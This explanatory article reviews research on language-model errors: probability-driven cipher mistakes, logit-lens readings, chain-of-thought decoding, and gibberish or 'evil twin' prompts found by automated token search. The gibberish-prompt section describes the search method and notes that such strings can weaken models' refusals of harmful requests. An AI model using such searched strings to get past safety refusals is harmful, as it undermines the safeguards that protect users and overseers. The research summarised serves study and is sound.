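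A model often writes a real emoji as several tokens, which complicates this picture slightly. *UTF-8 Plumbing* (Firestone, Ugare and colleagues, 2025) explains that many tokenizers start from the 256 possible bytes, so they can represent any character, even one without its own token. The model may therefore settle on the wrong emoji over two or three tokens rather than all at once.

### Reading the layers with the logit lens

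Vogel's evidence for the combined vector comes from the logit lens, a way of translating a model's intermediate vectors into tokens. Logits are the scores that a model gives to tokens before it converts them into probabilities. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by a writer who uses the name nostalgebraist, introduced the method with GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and ends by multiplying its last vector, a list of 1,600 numbers, by a matrix *W* with a row for each of its 50,257 tokens. The lens applies the same matrix to the vector *h* from an earlier layer *ℓ*:

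scores at layer *ℓ* = *W* *h*ₗ

The result shows which token the model would favor if it stopped at that layer. In one example, GPT-2 was given a text up to "model with 175", where the next word was "billion". Its middle layers favored "million", and its last layer favored a comma, which was also wrong. Datta and colleagues used this method to find out how late in their layers small models settle on a wrong letter count.

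The lens works because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so earlier vectors tend to stay in a form that the final matrix can decode. Nothing guarantees this, and in GPT-Neo, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the readings often make little sense before the last layer. The lens can also miss information. In one of nostalgebraist's examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word appeared in the lens's output only for the last few layers. The earlier layers must have carried it in a form that the lens did not reveal.

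According to Spicker, the lens shows the model combining "seahorse" and "emoji" in its late layers. This reading of the vector supports the first step of Vogel's explanation but does not establish that the combination produces the wrong emoji. A stronger test would replace the "seahorse" part of the vector with "dolphin" and check whether the model then writes a dolphin emoji. The lens also requires access to a model's internal vectors. Of the models that Spicker says Vogel compared, only Llama 3 has public weights, so for ChatGPT and Claude the explanation is an extrapolation from similar behavior.

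There is separate evidence that a model can discover an error by reading its own output. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examined models that went off topic because researchers had altered their internal vectors, then stopped and restarted their answers. Inserting off-topic text into an answer was enough on its own to trigger a restart. The restarts are therefore not clear evidence that the model was monitoring itself, even though certain internal features were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic text as in answers without a correction. A fish emoji after the words "seahorse emoji" could well trigger a restart in the same way, although the study did not test emojis.

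A model may be able to correct an error without understanding it well. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* quotes a user called van der Meulen, who thinks the model is continuing a common pattern in its training text, where people make a statement and then correct it. This is compatible with Vogel's explanation, in which the model also corrects itself after producing the wrong emoji.

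### A missing emoji or a false belief

Spicker seems wrong to conclude that the models' knowledge of the world is correct, that the fault lies in the vocabulary, and that more factual training would therefore not help. The models' knowledge wrongly includes a seahorse emoji in Unicode, and a model with the correct information could say in ordinary words that none exists. The vocabulary does not prevent a model from writing the emoji, since a model with a byte-level tokenizer could write one if Unicode had given it a code.

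Results from later models support this. In one Opper poll, all six models answered that the emoji exists. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a squid emoji, identified it as a squid, and then concluded that there was probably no seahorse emoji after all. In the poll where GPT-5 recommended a keyboard search, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 all answered no. These three could not have produced a seahorse emoji either, but their answer did not require one.

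## Accuracy that depends on how probable the right answer is

Language models miss some answers that they are able to write, just because those answers are unlikely text. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the messages were ordinary sentences, but only 13% when they were jumbled words. The cipher replaces each letter by a fixed rule, so a person can decode a message letter by letter without knowing whether the result makes sense.

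### Predicting errors from training

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted this effect from the way developers train language models. Their method is to ask what problem a system developed to solve, and then to look for tasks where a good solution to that problem would cause trouble. The human spine, for example, evolved in animals that walked on four legs, which may be why people who walk on two get back pain. A language model spends most of its training predicting the next token of internet text. Habits that help with prediction should therefore affect its answers even when someone asks for something quite different, such as reversing a list. The researchers made three predictions:

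- **Output probability:** models are more accurate when the right answer is a probable piece of text.
- **Task frequency:** models are more accurate at tasks that are common on the internet than at rare tasks of the same complexity.
- **Input probability:** models are sometimes more accurate when the text they receive is probable, but this effect is weaker.

The predictions are that some tasks are harder for models than others, though not necessarily impossible. They also cover tasks with only one right answer, where probability should make no difference.

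An ordinary test could easily miss the first effect. Someone testing whether a model can decode a cipher would probably encode real sentences, and nearly all of those are fairly probable.

### How "owl" becomes "own"

A shift cipher moves every letter forward in the alphabet by a fixed number of places and starts again at "a" after "z". The version with a shift of 13, called rot-13, is popular in online forums, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. To decode a message, we move each letter back 13 places. Suppose a message ends with the word "bjy":

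| | First letter | Second letter | Third letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter in the message | b | j | y |
| Its place in the alphabet | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| 13 places back | 2 − 13 + 26 = 15 | 10 − 13 + 26 = 23 | 25 − 13 = 12 |
| Decoded letter | o | w | l |

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sentence in rot-13 that decodes to "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded everything correctly except the last word, which it gave as "own". The error changed one letter and made the sentence much more natural.

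Bayes' rule shows why we might expect this. A model has to find the most probable output given the input, and

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

The last term is the same for every candidate answer, so the choice depends on the other two. P(input | output) measures how well a candidate fits the coded message, and P(output) measures how probable the candidate is as text. If a model had mastered the cipher, P("bjy" | "own") would be exactly zero, and it would not matter how natural "own" sounds. But a neural network rarely assigns a probability of exactly zero.

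A model can give the wrong word even when it has little doubt about the cipher, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the model gives the letters "bjy" a probability of 0.9 if the word is "owl" and 0.001 if it is "own". After "building a bridge of their", it gives "own" a probability of 0.3 and "owl" 0.00001. Multiplying the two probabilities for each word gives 0.0003 for "own" and 0.000009 for "owl", so the wrong word comes out about 33 times as probable, even though the model's reading of the cipher strongly favors the right one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model's answers should look as if it computed these two terms separately, not that it actually does.

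The same reasoning explains why the probability of the output should affect accuracy more than the probability of the input. The output's probability affects the answer whenever the model is at all uncertain. The input's probability matters only if the model needs training on that particular input, and models can often apply what they have learned to new text.

Rot-13 can test this because encoding and decoding are the same operation (13 is half of 26), but encoding produces improbable text and decoding produces probable text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly but encoded only 21%. Encoded text probably also takes more tokens to write, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Reversing word order mostly avoids this problem because the words stay the same. GPT-4 put backwards sentences into normal order correctly 97% of the time, and reversed normal sentences correctly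 86% of the time.

Input probability had a large effect in only one of the tasks, giving a public figure's date of birth. GPT-4 was right 99% of the time for the people mentioned most often on web pages and 23% of the time for those mentioned least. Nobody can work out a birthday from a name, so the errors reflect ordinary ignorance rather than an inhuman failure.

### Probable and improbable answers

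The preprint tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The models did eleven tasks, and in most cases they had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought.

To vary the probability of the answer, the researchers started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made a less probable set by replacing some words with unlikely ones that kept the sentence grammatical, which turned the example into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For the least probable set, they shuffled all the words of these altered sentences except the first and last, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They used GPT-2 to estimate the probability of each sentence.

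GPT-4's accuracy was higher for probable answers on all five tasks in which the researchers varied the output this way or, for acronyms, by using common and rare words:

| Task | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a message in rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
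| Form an acronym from first letters | 76% | 67% |

In the article task, the model receives a sentence such as "It does not specify time a limit" and has to move "a" to its proper place. When the right answer was a jumble of words, GPT-4 often changed more than the position of the articles. In one case it turned a jumble beginning "It few with it to lying take" into a sentence beginning "It flew with a few kinds to take", which is closer to English but was not what the instructions asked for. The input and output in this task are nearly the same text, so their effects on accuracy are hard to separate, although further experiments suggested that the output mattered more.

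The other models showed the same pattern, with two exceptions. Gemini 1.0 could not decode any of the cipher messages, and Claude 3 formed rare acronyms about as well as common ones.

A jumbled sentence is ungrammatical as well as improbable, so either property could explain a model's errors. The "owl" sentence comes from an experiment that avoids this problem. The researchers replaced one word in each news sentence with a similar word that left the sentence grammatical but implausible, then encoded the result in rot-13. When decoding these sentences, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the original, more probable sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 wrote that names "were changed for security reasons" where the message had "chanted", and "collaborate with others" where it had "otters". This is stronger evidence than the difference in accuracy, because the theory predicted which wrong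 answer the models would give.

Models also tend to count more accurately when the answer is a common number. When McCoy and colleagues asked how many words were in a list of up to 100, most models did best when the answer was a multiple of ten, because people write those numbers more often. GPT-4's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.84 with how common the number is on the internet, compared with 0.70 with its size. This may partly come from a tendency to answer with round numbers (GPT-4 once counted 29 letters as 30), just as the small models tend to answer "1" when they count letters.

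### Common and rare versions of a task

The same rule decodes all 25 possible shifts, but shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are much more common than the others in a large sample of web text. A shift of 1 is the simplest example for an explanation, Julius Caesar used 3, and forums use 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the ordinary sentences with each of these shifts and less than 3% with any other. It scored 82% with a shift of 1, 2% with a shift of 2, and 76% with a shift of 3.

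In a shift cipher, a shift of 12 is no more complex than a shift of 13, but it is less than a hundredth as common. When GPT-4 was given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It decoded the same sentence correctly when the shift was 13. Claude 3 did well on some of the rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it also did unusually well at 13. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, decoded at most 36% of ordinary text with a shift of 12.

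The wrong answers on rare shifts are often famous quotations. GPT-4 decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities, written with a shift of 10, as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The Bayesian argument predicts this too, because if a model can get almost no information from the coded message, all candidate answers fit it about equally well, and the choice depends on which text is probable in general.

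The prompt also affects which text is probable. GPT-4 decoded a message with a shift of 2, "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time," as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time." "Decryption" is generally a much rarer word than "decision", but it becomes more likely after instructions about ciphers, so general word frequency alone would not explain the error.

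Similar differences appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 was right 33% of the time when it had to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It correctly formed acronyms from the first letters of words 76% of the time, but from the second letters only 3% of the time.

Sorting provides a useful comparison, because it includes a pair of tasks that are about equally common:

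| Order | Mentions in the web sample | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Words, alphabetical | 95,942 | 80% |
| Words, reverse alphabetical | 629 | 32% |
| Numbers, ascending | 21,562 | 82% |
| Numbers, descending | 31,378 | 80% |

GPT-4 had trouble with reverse order only where reverse order is rare. But people also learn the alphabet forwards, so they might find the second task harder than the first too.

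Frequency does not fully explain GPT-4's accuracy. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in the web sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may have contained more cipher tutorials, which tend to use shifts of 1 and 3, and fewer forum posts than their sample. They could not check this because OpenAI has not published the training data.

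### Could something else explain the effect?

Tokenization may make ciphers harder overall, since ciphers work on letters and tokens hide them, but it doesn't explain why improbable answers are harder than probable ones. GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words. When the researchers replaced words to make sentences less probable, they chose replacements with the same number of letters and tokens. Most importantly, the effect was also large for reversing a list and swapping articles, neither of which involves letters.

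Accuracy is far lower for a shift of 2 than for a shift of 1 or 3, so difficulty doesn't explain the results for different shifts either. If larger shifts were harder because they require more counting, accuracy for a shift of 2 would be between the other two.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 to decode step by step, its accuracy rose, but it still did better with probable sentences and common shifts. A version of GPT-4 that could run programs seemed to do much better in informal tests, as their theory would predict, because a program that shifts letters takes no account of which words are likely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason, still ranged from 47% to 92% on the cipher depending on how probable the answer was.

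The experiments give less support to the idea that predicting the *next* token is what matters. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models text would probably favor likely answers, and any system that learns from statistics would probably do better at common tasks. Training a model to fill in blanks reduces the reversal curse, but there is no obvious reason it would help a model decode "owl". The researchers also left out the later training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, which might strengthen or weaken the effect.

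Other cipher tests agree with these results but are harder to interpret. *CipherBank* (2025) reports that models decrypt structured text better than less structured, specialized text, and concludes that they rely on familiar language instead of strictly applying the rule. But these kinds of text can differ in many ways besides probability.

### What happens in a chain of thought

A chain of thought helps models decode shift ciphers less than one might expect, given that a model can decode one letter at a time and then put the letters together. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) studied why in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 to decode single words with every shift from 1 to 25. Each word had seven letters and two tokens, and they ranged from the most probable, such as "mariner" and "paywall", to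 the least probable, such as "xcbrouw".

Without a chain of thought, GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts. Writing out each letter raised its average to 32%. It was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. It would have been nearly perfect with letters too if it had simply applied the rule in the same way.

Prabhakar and colleagues found that three factors shaped the results:

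- **Noise:** accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and then recovered at the largest shifts. This makes sense if the model counts through the alphabet and sometimes slips. It can decode a shift of 25 by moving back 25 places or forward 1, so the number of steps per letter is the smaller of *n* and 26 − *n*.
- **Memorization:** a shift of 13 requires the most steps, but accuracy rose sharply there.
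- **Probability:** with a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and 26% of the least probable.

Rare errors add up here, as they do with close carries in long sums. If the model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, it has an 81% chance of correctly decoding a seven-letter word with a shift of 3, which takes 21 steps, and a 43% chance with a shift of 12, which takes 84. Some of GPT-4's errors were less random. With a shift of 22, for example, it should have gone back 22 places or forward 4, but it sometimes went back 4.

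The researchers also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with the word it gave at the end. If the steps produce S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model might write "STAY". For two of the shifts, they counted how often the steps and the final answer were right, out of 100 words each:

| Shift and type of word | Steps right | Final answer right | Wrong steps, right answer | Right steps, wrong answer |
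|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, probable | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| 4, improbable | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| 13, probable | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| 13, improbable | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

With a shift of 13, GPT-4's letter-by-letter steps were right equally often for probable and improbable words, so the whole difference between 70% and 26% arose when it turned the letters into an answer. For probable words, it usually corrected its own mistakes. With a shift of 4, it decoded 21 of the improbable words correctly letter by letter but then gave the wrong final answer for 14 of them.

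The corrections were more common with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 4, even for improbable words. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had memorized enough rot-13 to decode words directly, so it could still reach the right answer when its steps went wrong.

Another experiment shows that the steps do matter. When the researchers told GPT-4 to think of each letter but write an asterisk in its place, it did about as badly as with no steps. It needed the letters in its context, even though it did not always copy them.

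Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combines memorization with a noisy kind of reasoning. A statistical analysis of its answers supports this, showing clear effects of the probability of the output, the frequency of the shift and the number of steps. They studied only one task, which they chose because it separates these factors unusually well, whereas in most tasks the common cases are also the easy ones.

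### When the likelier answer is the better one

Favoring probable text is a mistake when decoding a cipher, because the message has to be recovered exactly. But much of the text people give models contains errors, and the more likely reading is then often right. Most people would want a model to read "prbolem" as "problem", for example.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on correcting speech recognition transcripts of West Frisian, a language of the northern Netherlands. On one set of recordings, the model improved 54.9% of the sentences and made 7.5% worse. On another, it improved 35.1% and made a relatively larger share worse.

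The same tendency causes trouble when someone needs an exact copy. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, tested 15 systems that transcribe images of pages. They scrambled the inner letters of some words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and printed the pages clearly enough to be read without guessing. Two traditional programs, which recognize characters without a language model, never restored the original word. Among the systems built on language models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% of the scrambled English words, and olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for transcription, restored 59%. Errors also increased in the unaltered words, and in one Qwen model they were about seven times as common as on pages without scrambled words. Lee and colleagues point out that such changes could matter in legal documents, medical records and historical manuscripts.

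They attribute the rewriting to the models' knowledge of language, and a smaller comparison supports this. *LinguDistill* (2026) describes a way to restore the language skills that a model can lose when developers train it to process images. The restored model misread 11 of 50 meaningless strings, such as reading "PEAEC" as "peace", while a version with weaker language skills misread 4.

However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words in the test by Lee and colleagues, although it presumably models English better than the small models that restored many. This fits the Bayesian argument, in which the higher probability of "standard" than of "sdanartd" changes the answer only if the model's reading of the page is uncertain.

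## Gibberish and irrelevant prompts that steer a model

A program can search for a prompt that makes a language model produce a chosen output. It swaps tokens in the prompt and keeps the swaps that make the output more probable, until the model produces that output from a string that looks like noise. Researchers have shown that such strings can also weaken models' refusals of harmful requests. Experiments with harmless target outputs are enough to study why a model responds to text that means nothing to a reader.

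### Nonsense that produces a chosen sentence

Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, ran such a search on two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on Llama and trained on user-shared conversations. Their targets included the opening sentences of Wikipedia articles, news headlines and the first lines of company emails. A string counted as a success only if the model's reply contained the target word for word. The search succeeded for 66% of the Wikipedia sentences and 35% of the emails with the smaller Vicuna, and for 40% and 20% with the smaller Llama.

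With targets of up to 10 tokens, the success rate was 91% for Vicuna and 71% for Llama, but with targets of more than 22 tokens it fell below 20% and 10%. If Vicuna had a fixed chance of going wrong at each token, a 91% success rate at 10 tokens would imply about 80% at 23, far above the observed rate. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the string mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, since each later token also depends on the ones the model has already written.

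Success also depended on the probability of the target. When the target was a random string of tokens, the search succeeded less than 3% of the time. Gibberish can therefore steer a model towards ordinary sentences much more easily than towards other gibberish, just as models decode a cipher more accurately when the message is an ordinary sentence. The pattern was weaker among ordinary targets. Kinds of text to which the models assigned lower probability were harder to produce on average, but there was no clear trend across individual sentences.

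A gibberish prompt can even work better than a plain request. When asked to repeat a given Wikipedia sentence, the smaller Llama gave the sentence's tokens a typical probability of 15% (an average penalty of 1.9 per token). After the gibberish, the typical probability was 55% (an average penalty of 0.60). But Llama may have tended to start its reply to the request with a polite phrase, which would raise the penalty even if it then repeated the sentence perfectly. For Vicuna, the plain request worked better.

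The strings were not entirely random. On average, about 2 of a string's 20 tokens also occurred in the target, though strings with more of these tokens were not significantly more successful. Strings for Wikipedia sentences often contained "Wikipedia" or "wiki", even though the targets never included the site's name, and strings for headlines sometimes contained "news" or "title". The search had therefore found words that the models associate with the target's type of text.

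Cherepanova and Zou also measured conditional entropy, which is how uncertain a token remains once the token before it is known. It was 12.06 for natural prompts, 13.08 for the gibberish prompts and 13.35 for random tokens, which puts the gibberish about a fifth of the way from random to natural. Words that recur across many of the gibberish prompts, such as "wiki", could account for part of the difference from random tokens.

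Small changes usually broke the strings. Removing a single token cut the success rate to below 20% according to the paper's introduction, or below 30% according to a later section. Removing the punctuation from Llama's strings stopped 97% of them from working. A person can usually still follow an instruction that is missing a word or a comma.

### Evil twins

A search can also look for a string that works like a readable prompt, rather than one that produces a fixed sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took 100 ordinary prompts, such as "Describe the star formation process", and collected 100 of Vicuna's answers to each. For each prompt, they then searched for another that made those answers as probable as possible. They call the results evil twins because they are garbled but have nearly the same effect as the originals.

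To measure how close a twin *p* comes to the original prompt *p*\*, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

distance = average of [ln P(*d* | *p*\*) − ln P(*d* | *p*)]

The average is over answers *d* that the model gives to the original prompt. The distance is zero if each answer has the same probability under both prompts.

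For comparison, the researchers showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt. For the star prompt, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which was at a distance of 16.3 from the original, while the evil twin was at 4.4. A typical answer to the original prompt was thus about 80 times less probable after the twin and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. Over an answer of 100 tokens, a factor of 12 million amounts to a probability about 15% lower at each token.

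The search had an advantage over GPT-4 because it could test its candidates on the same measure used to compare the results. It beat GPT-4's guesses for 92% of the prompts when it started from those guesses, but for only 54% when it started from arbitrary tokens. Melamed and colleagues also tried to make the twins more readable by limiting the search to common English tokens or penalizing improbable text. These changes reduced the number of strange characters, but the twins did not match the originals any better.

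Evil twins also work on models that weren't used to find them. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 twins found with Vicuna to 14 models and had GPT-4 grade how well each reply answered the original prompt. At least half of the twins got the top grade on every model except Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, where 36 did. On GPT-4 itself, 62 did. Google's Gemini Pro had the most, with 75, compared with 71 for the Vicuna model used in the search.

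The twins in this test came from searches that started with GPT-4's readable guesses, and many still contain parts of those guesses. The twin of a prompt about ways to aerate soil, for example, still includes the words "aerate soil". A model or a person who finds those words among fragments of other languages can make a good guess at what the user wants. The transfer results don't show how much the unreadable tokens contribute, so they don't establish that language models share a hidden language.

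### A separate pathway or damaged English

Two studies from the same research group in Barcelona reach rather different conclusions about what these strings are to a model. The earlier one, *Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023), compared prompts for retrieving facts, such as the continent a place belongs to. Some prompts were written by people, and others were made of tokens found by an automatic search. A third set consisted of vectors that the search had adjusted freely, so they did not correspond to any tokens. On OPT-1.3b, a small Meta model, the human prompts led to the right answer 29% of the time, the machine-made tokens 46%, and the free vectors 58%.

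The researchers then recorded which units in the model's layers became active. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap ranged from 33 to 66 between two prompts of the same type and from 13 to 26 between prompts of different types. A simple classifier could also identify a prompt's type from the activity in any layer. The units typical of human prompts responded mostly to well-formed English words. In the smaller of the two models tested, the units typical of machine-made tokens often responded to programming terms, numbers and punctuation. Kervadec and colleagues conclude that the models had accidentally developed a separate pathway for unnatural text. The pathway must come from training, since the same search found almost nothing that worked on untrained copies of the model.

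This evidence has some weak points. Only four units in each model met the criteria for being typical of machine-made tokens, so the description of what such units respond to is based on very few examples. The human prompts for each fact were close paraphrases of one another, so high overlap among them is unsurprising. The comparison did not include unusual natural text, such as computer code or a list of ingredients, which might also activate different units from an English sentence. The difference between human prompts and machine-made tokens was smaller in the larger model, and both models were small by current standards.

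The later study has all three of these researchers among its four authors. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, looked at the strings token by token. They took unfinished passages from Wikipedia, recorded how a model continued each one, and searched for a 10-token string that produced the same continuation. Their main results come from 208 such strings for Pythia-6.9B, an open model with 6.9 billion weights. They sorted the tokens by what happened when they deleted or replaced them:

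- **The last token** almost never tolerated a change. Most neighbouring tokens inside a string never occur together in the model's training text, but the last token and the first token of the continuation form a pair about as common as pairs in natural text.
- **Prunable tokens** made no difference to the continuation. The researchers could shorten 73% of the strings, by an average of 2.6 tokens. These tokens probably remain because the search has to fill all ten places with something.
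- **Fillers** had to be present, but hundreds of unrelated tokens would do in their place.
- **Keywords** had few substitutes, usually related in meaning. "Tehran" could become "Iran", and "Ireland" could become "Irish".

One string that led the model to write "attack the body's own tissues" contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", so the continuation is understandable. Changing a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in another string, the model called the city the largest in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona. But such cases were uncommon. Only about 3% of the replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in those cases the new word was closer in meaning to the replacement keyword than the old word was only 59% of the time.

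Human experts could also tell which tokens mattered. The tokens they marked as important had a median of 2 substitutes that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the other tokens. But the experts were the paper's four authors, and they could see the continuation while marking the tokens. The result therefore shows that the strings make some sense in hindsight, but not that a person could predict from a string what the model will write.

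In the study's most useful test, the researchers deleted an average of 61% of the tokens from the original Wikipedia passages, and Pythia still continued them in exactly the same way. The remaining text often read like a telegram. In these passages too, the last token mattered most, and the others included fillers and keywords. The gibberish may therefore work because of the way models process all text. A search limited to a few tokens produces something like natural text without most of its grammar.

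But even in gibberish, the order of the tokens matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled all the tokens of a string, the new continuation had almost nothing in common with the old one, and keeping the last token in place barely helped. The effect of the other tokens therefore seems to depend on their order, perhaps because some of them are pieces of words or short phrases that have to stay together.

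The idea that some tokens do nothing also seems to conflict with a result from Melamed and colleagues. Replacing individual tokens with a placeholder for unknown text generally changed the model's behavior more in evil twins than in ordinary prompts, and for some models, very few tokens in the twins could be replaced without any effect. But the studies used different measures. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked whether the most probable continuation stayed the same, while Melamed and colleagues measured any change in the probabilities of a set of answers. A token can shift those probabilities slightly without changing which continuation is most probable. The results also depend on the model. Only 27% of the strings for OLMo-7B-Instruct, which was trained to follow instructions, had any token that could be removed.

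The findings about units and tokens are compatible. A string of keywords, code fragments and punctuation could well activate units that ordinary sentences do not, while the keywords and the last token determine most of what the model writes. The case for a pathway specific to nonsense is weaker, because deleting or replacing tokens has much the same effect in natural sentences.

### Training on garbled instructions

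If gibberish contains information that models can use, they should be able to answer questions about it and learn from it. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, searched for garbled versions of sentences from which two small models could reconstruct the originals. They then gave other models the garbled text along with a question in plain English. One set of texts stated invented facts about companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. The other consisted of simple arithmetic problems. These are the average scores of five models that the search had not used, including GPT-4o:

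| Version of the text | Invented facts | Arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Words shuffled, with symbols added | 54% | 27% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |

The middle row is the starting point of the search, so the search made the text easier for the models to use even though it still looked like nonsense. This suggests that the models get more from these strings than a few recognizable words. However, some of the original words remain. For example, the garbled version of a problem about starfish still includes "starfish", "arms" and the numbers. When the researchers prevented the search from using the original words, the results were much worse.

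Duan and colleagues also compared the garbled strings with texts from which they had deleted the less important tokens. On the arithmetic problems, Llama 3 70B scored 75% on the garbled strings and 24% on the texts with 70% of their tokens left. The comparison is less impressive than it seems, because deletion can remove a number the problem depends on. In the starfish example, it removed the 14, the number of arms on one of the animals.

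The training experiment used 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers. The researchers replaced each instruction with a garbled version, kept the answers in plain English, and fine-tuned three models on the result. GPT-4o then compared these models' replies with those of the same models fine-tuned on the readable instructions. The models trained on garbled instructions won 47% to 52% of the time, where 50% would be a tie.

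This result needs a control, because a model can learn a lot about how to reply from the answers alone. Duan and colleagues therefore also trained models on random tokens in place of the instructions and on no instructions at all. The average scores on a broad set of test questions were:

| Instructions used in training | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 55.7% | 60.5% | 76.0% |
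| Garbled | 54.7% | 60.5% | 74.8% |
| None | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

For the two smaller models, garbled instructions were only 2 to 3 points better than none, so most of the score did not depend on the instructions. The largest model gained nearly 12 points, which is much better evidence that it could use their content. The results did not carry over fully to mathematics, where models trained on garbled problems did worse than models trained on the originals. Duan and colleagues think those problems were too long for the search to garble well.

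### Readable prompts about something else

A prompt can be perfectly readable and still seem to have nothing to do with the question. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick had found in 2022 that irrelevant instructions could work as well as relevant ones after a little fine-tuning. Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, went further by searching for irrelevant prompts that work particularly well. Their method needs only the model's answers:

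1. A language model writes prompts in the style of, say, a ritual or a night watchman's instructions. It has orders to avoid the subject of the test and any advice about solving problems.
2. A filter rejects prompts that contain forbidden words. For arithmetic, these include "number", "fraction" and "calculate".
3. The researchers try the remaining prompts on practice questions, and the language model writes variations on the most successful ones.
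4. After several rounds, they choose the best prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another.

One of the winning prompts for arithmetic describes a bell in a canyon and tells the model to note a single echo. Batorski and colleagues tested four models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, science and reasoning about stories. They compared the spurious prompts with seven general-purpose prompts, such as an instruction to think step by step, and with PromptWizard, a program that writes a prompt for each benchmark and is allowed to mention the task. The average scores were:

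| Model | Spurious prompts | PromptWizard | Best general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 42.7% | 39.6% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 37.7% | 34.1% | 37.9% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 73.2% | 68.0% | 60.1% |

The general prompts were at a disadvantage because nobody had selected them using questions from the benchmarks. The comparison also leaves out the questions with no extra prompt, so we can't tell whether the bell prompt improved the model's answers or the other prompts made them worse. The second is plausible, since Qwen3.5-27B scored 92% on a test of grade-school arithmetic with its spurious prompt and between 47% and 83% with the general ones. Such low scores on easy problems suggest that some answers were cut short or were in a form that the scoring program could not read. The spurious prompts, by contrast, generally include instructions to be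 brief and to end with a line that begins "Final answer:".

A test with gibberish supports this explanation. Batorski and colleagues had the language model write prompts that were mostly meaningless characters, with a few words of English telling the model to answer directly and how to write the last line. With these prompts, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 54.4% with the readable spurious prompts and 41.1% with the best general prompt. Since gibberish worked about as well as the readable spurious text, the improvement may well come from the few plain English instructions that remained.

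The prompts also transferred badly to other benchmarks. OLMo got 90% of the grade-school problems right with the prompt found for them, but only 14% with the prompt found for a multiple-choice medical exam. Presumably, the medical prompt asks for the letter of an option, which doesn't help when the answer is a number. The prompts transferred much better between two mathematics tests.

To check that the prompts were irrelevant, the researchers compared the prompts' internal vectors with those of descriptions of the tasks. The spurious prompts were about as dissimilar to the descriptions as random texts were, including one about restoring a lighthouse lens. This shows that the prompts avoid the subject of the questions, but they can still describe the form of a task. Several prompts for multiple-choice tests describe four objects, only one of which fits or casts an unbroken shadow. A person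 who read one of these before a multiple-choice exam would easily see the connection.

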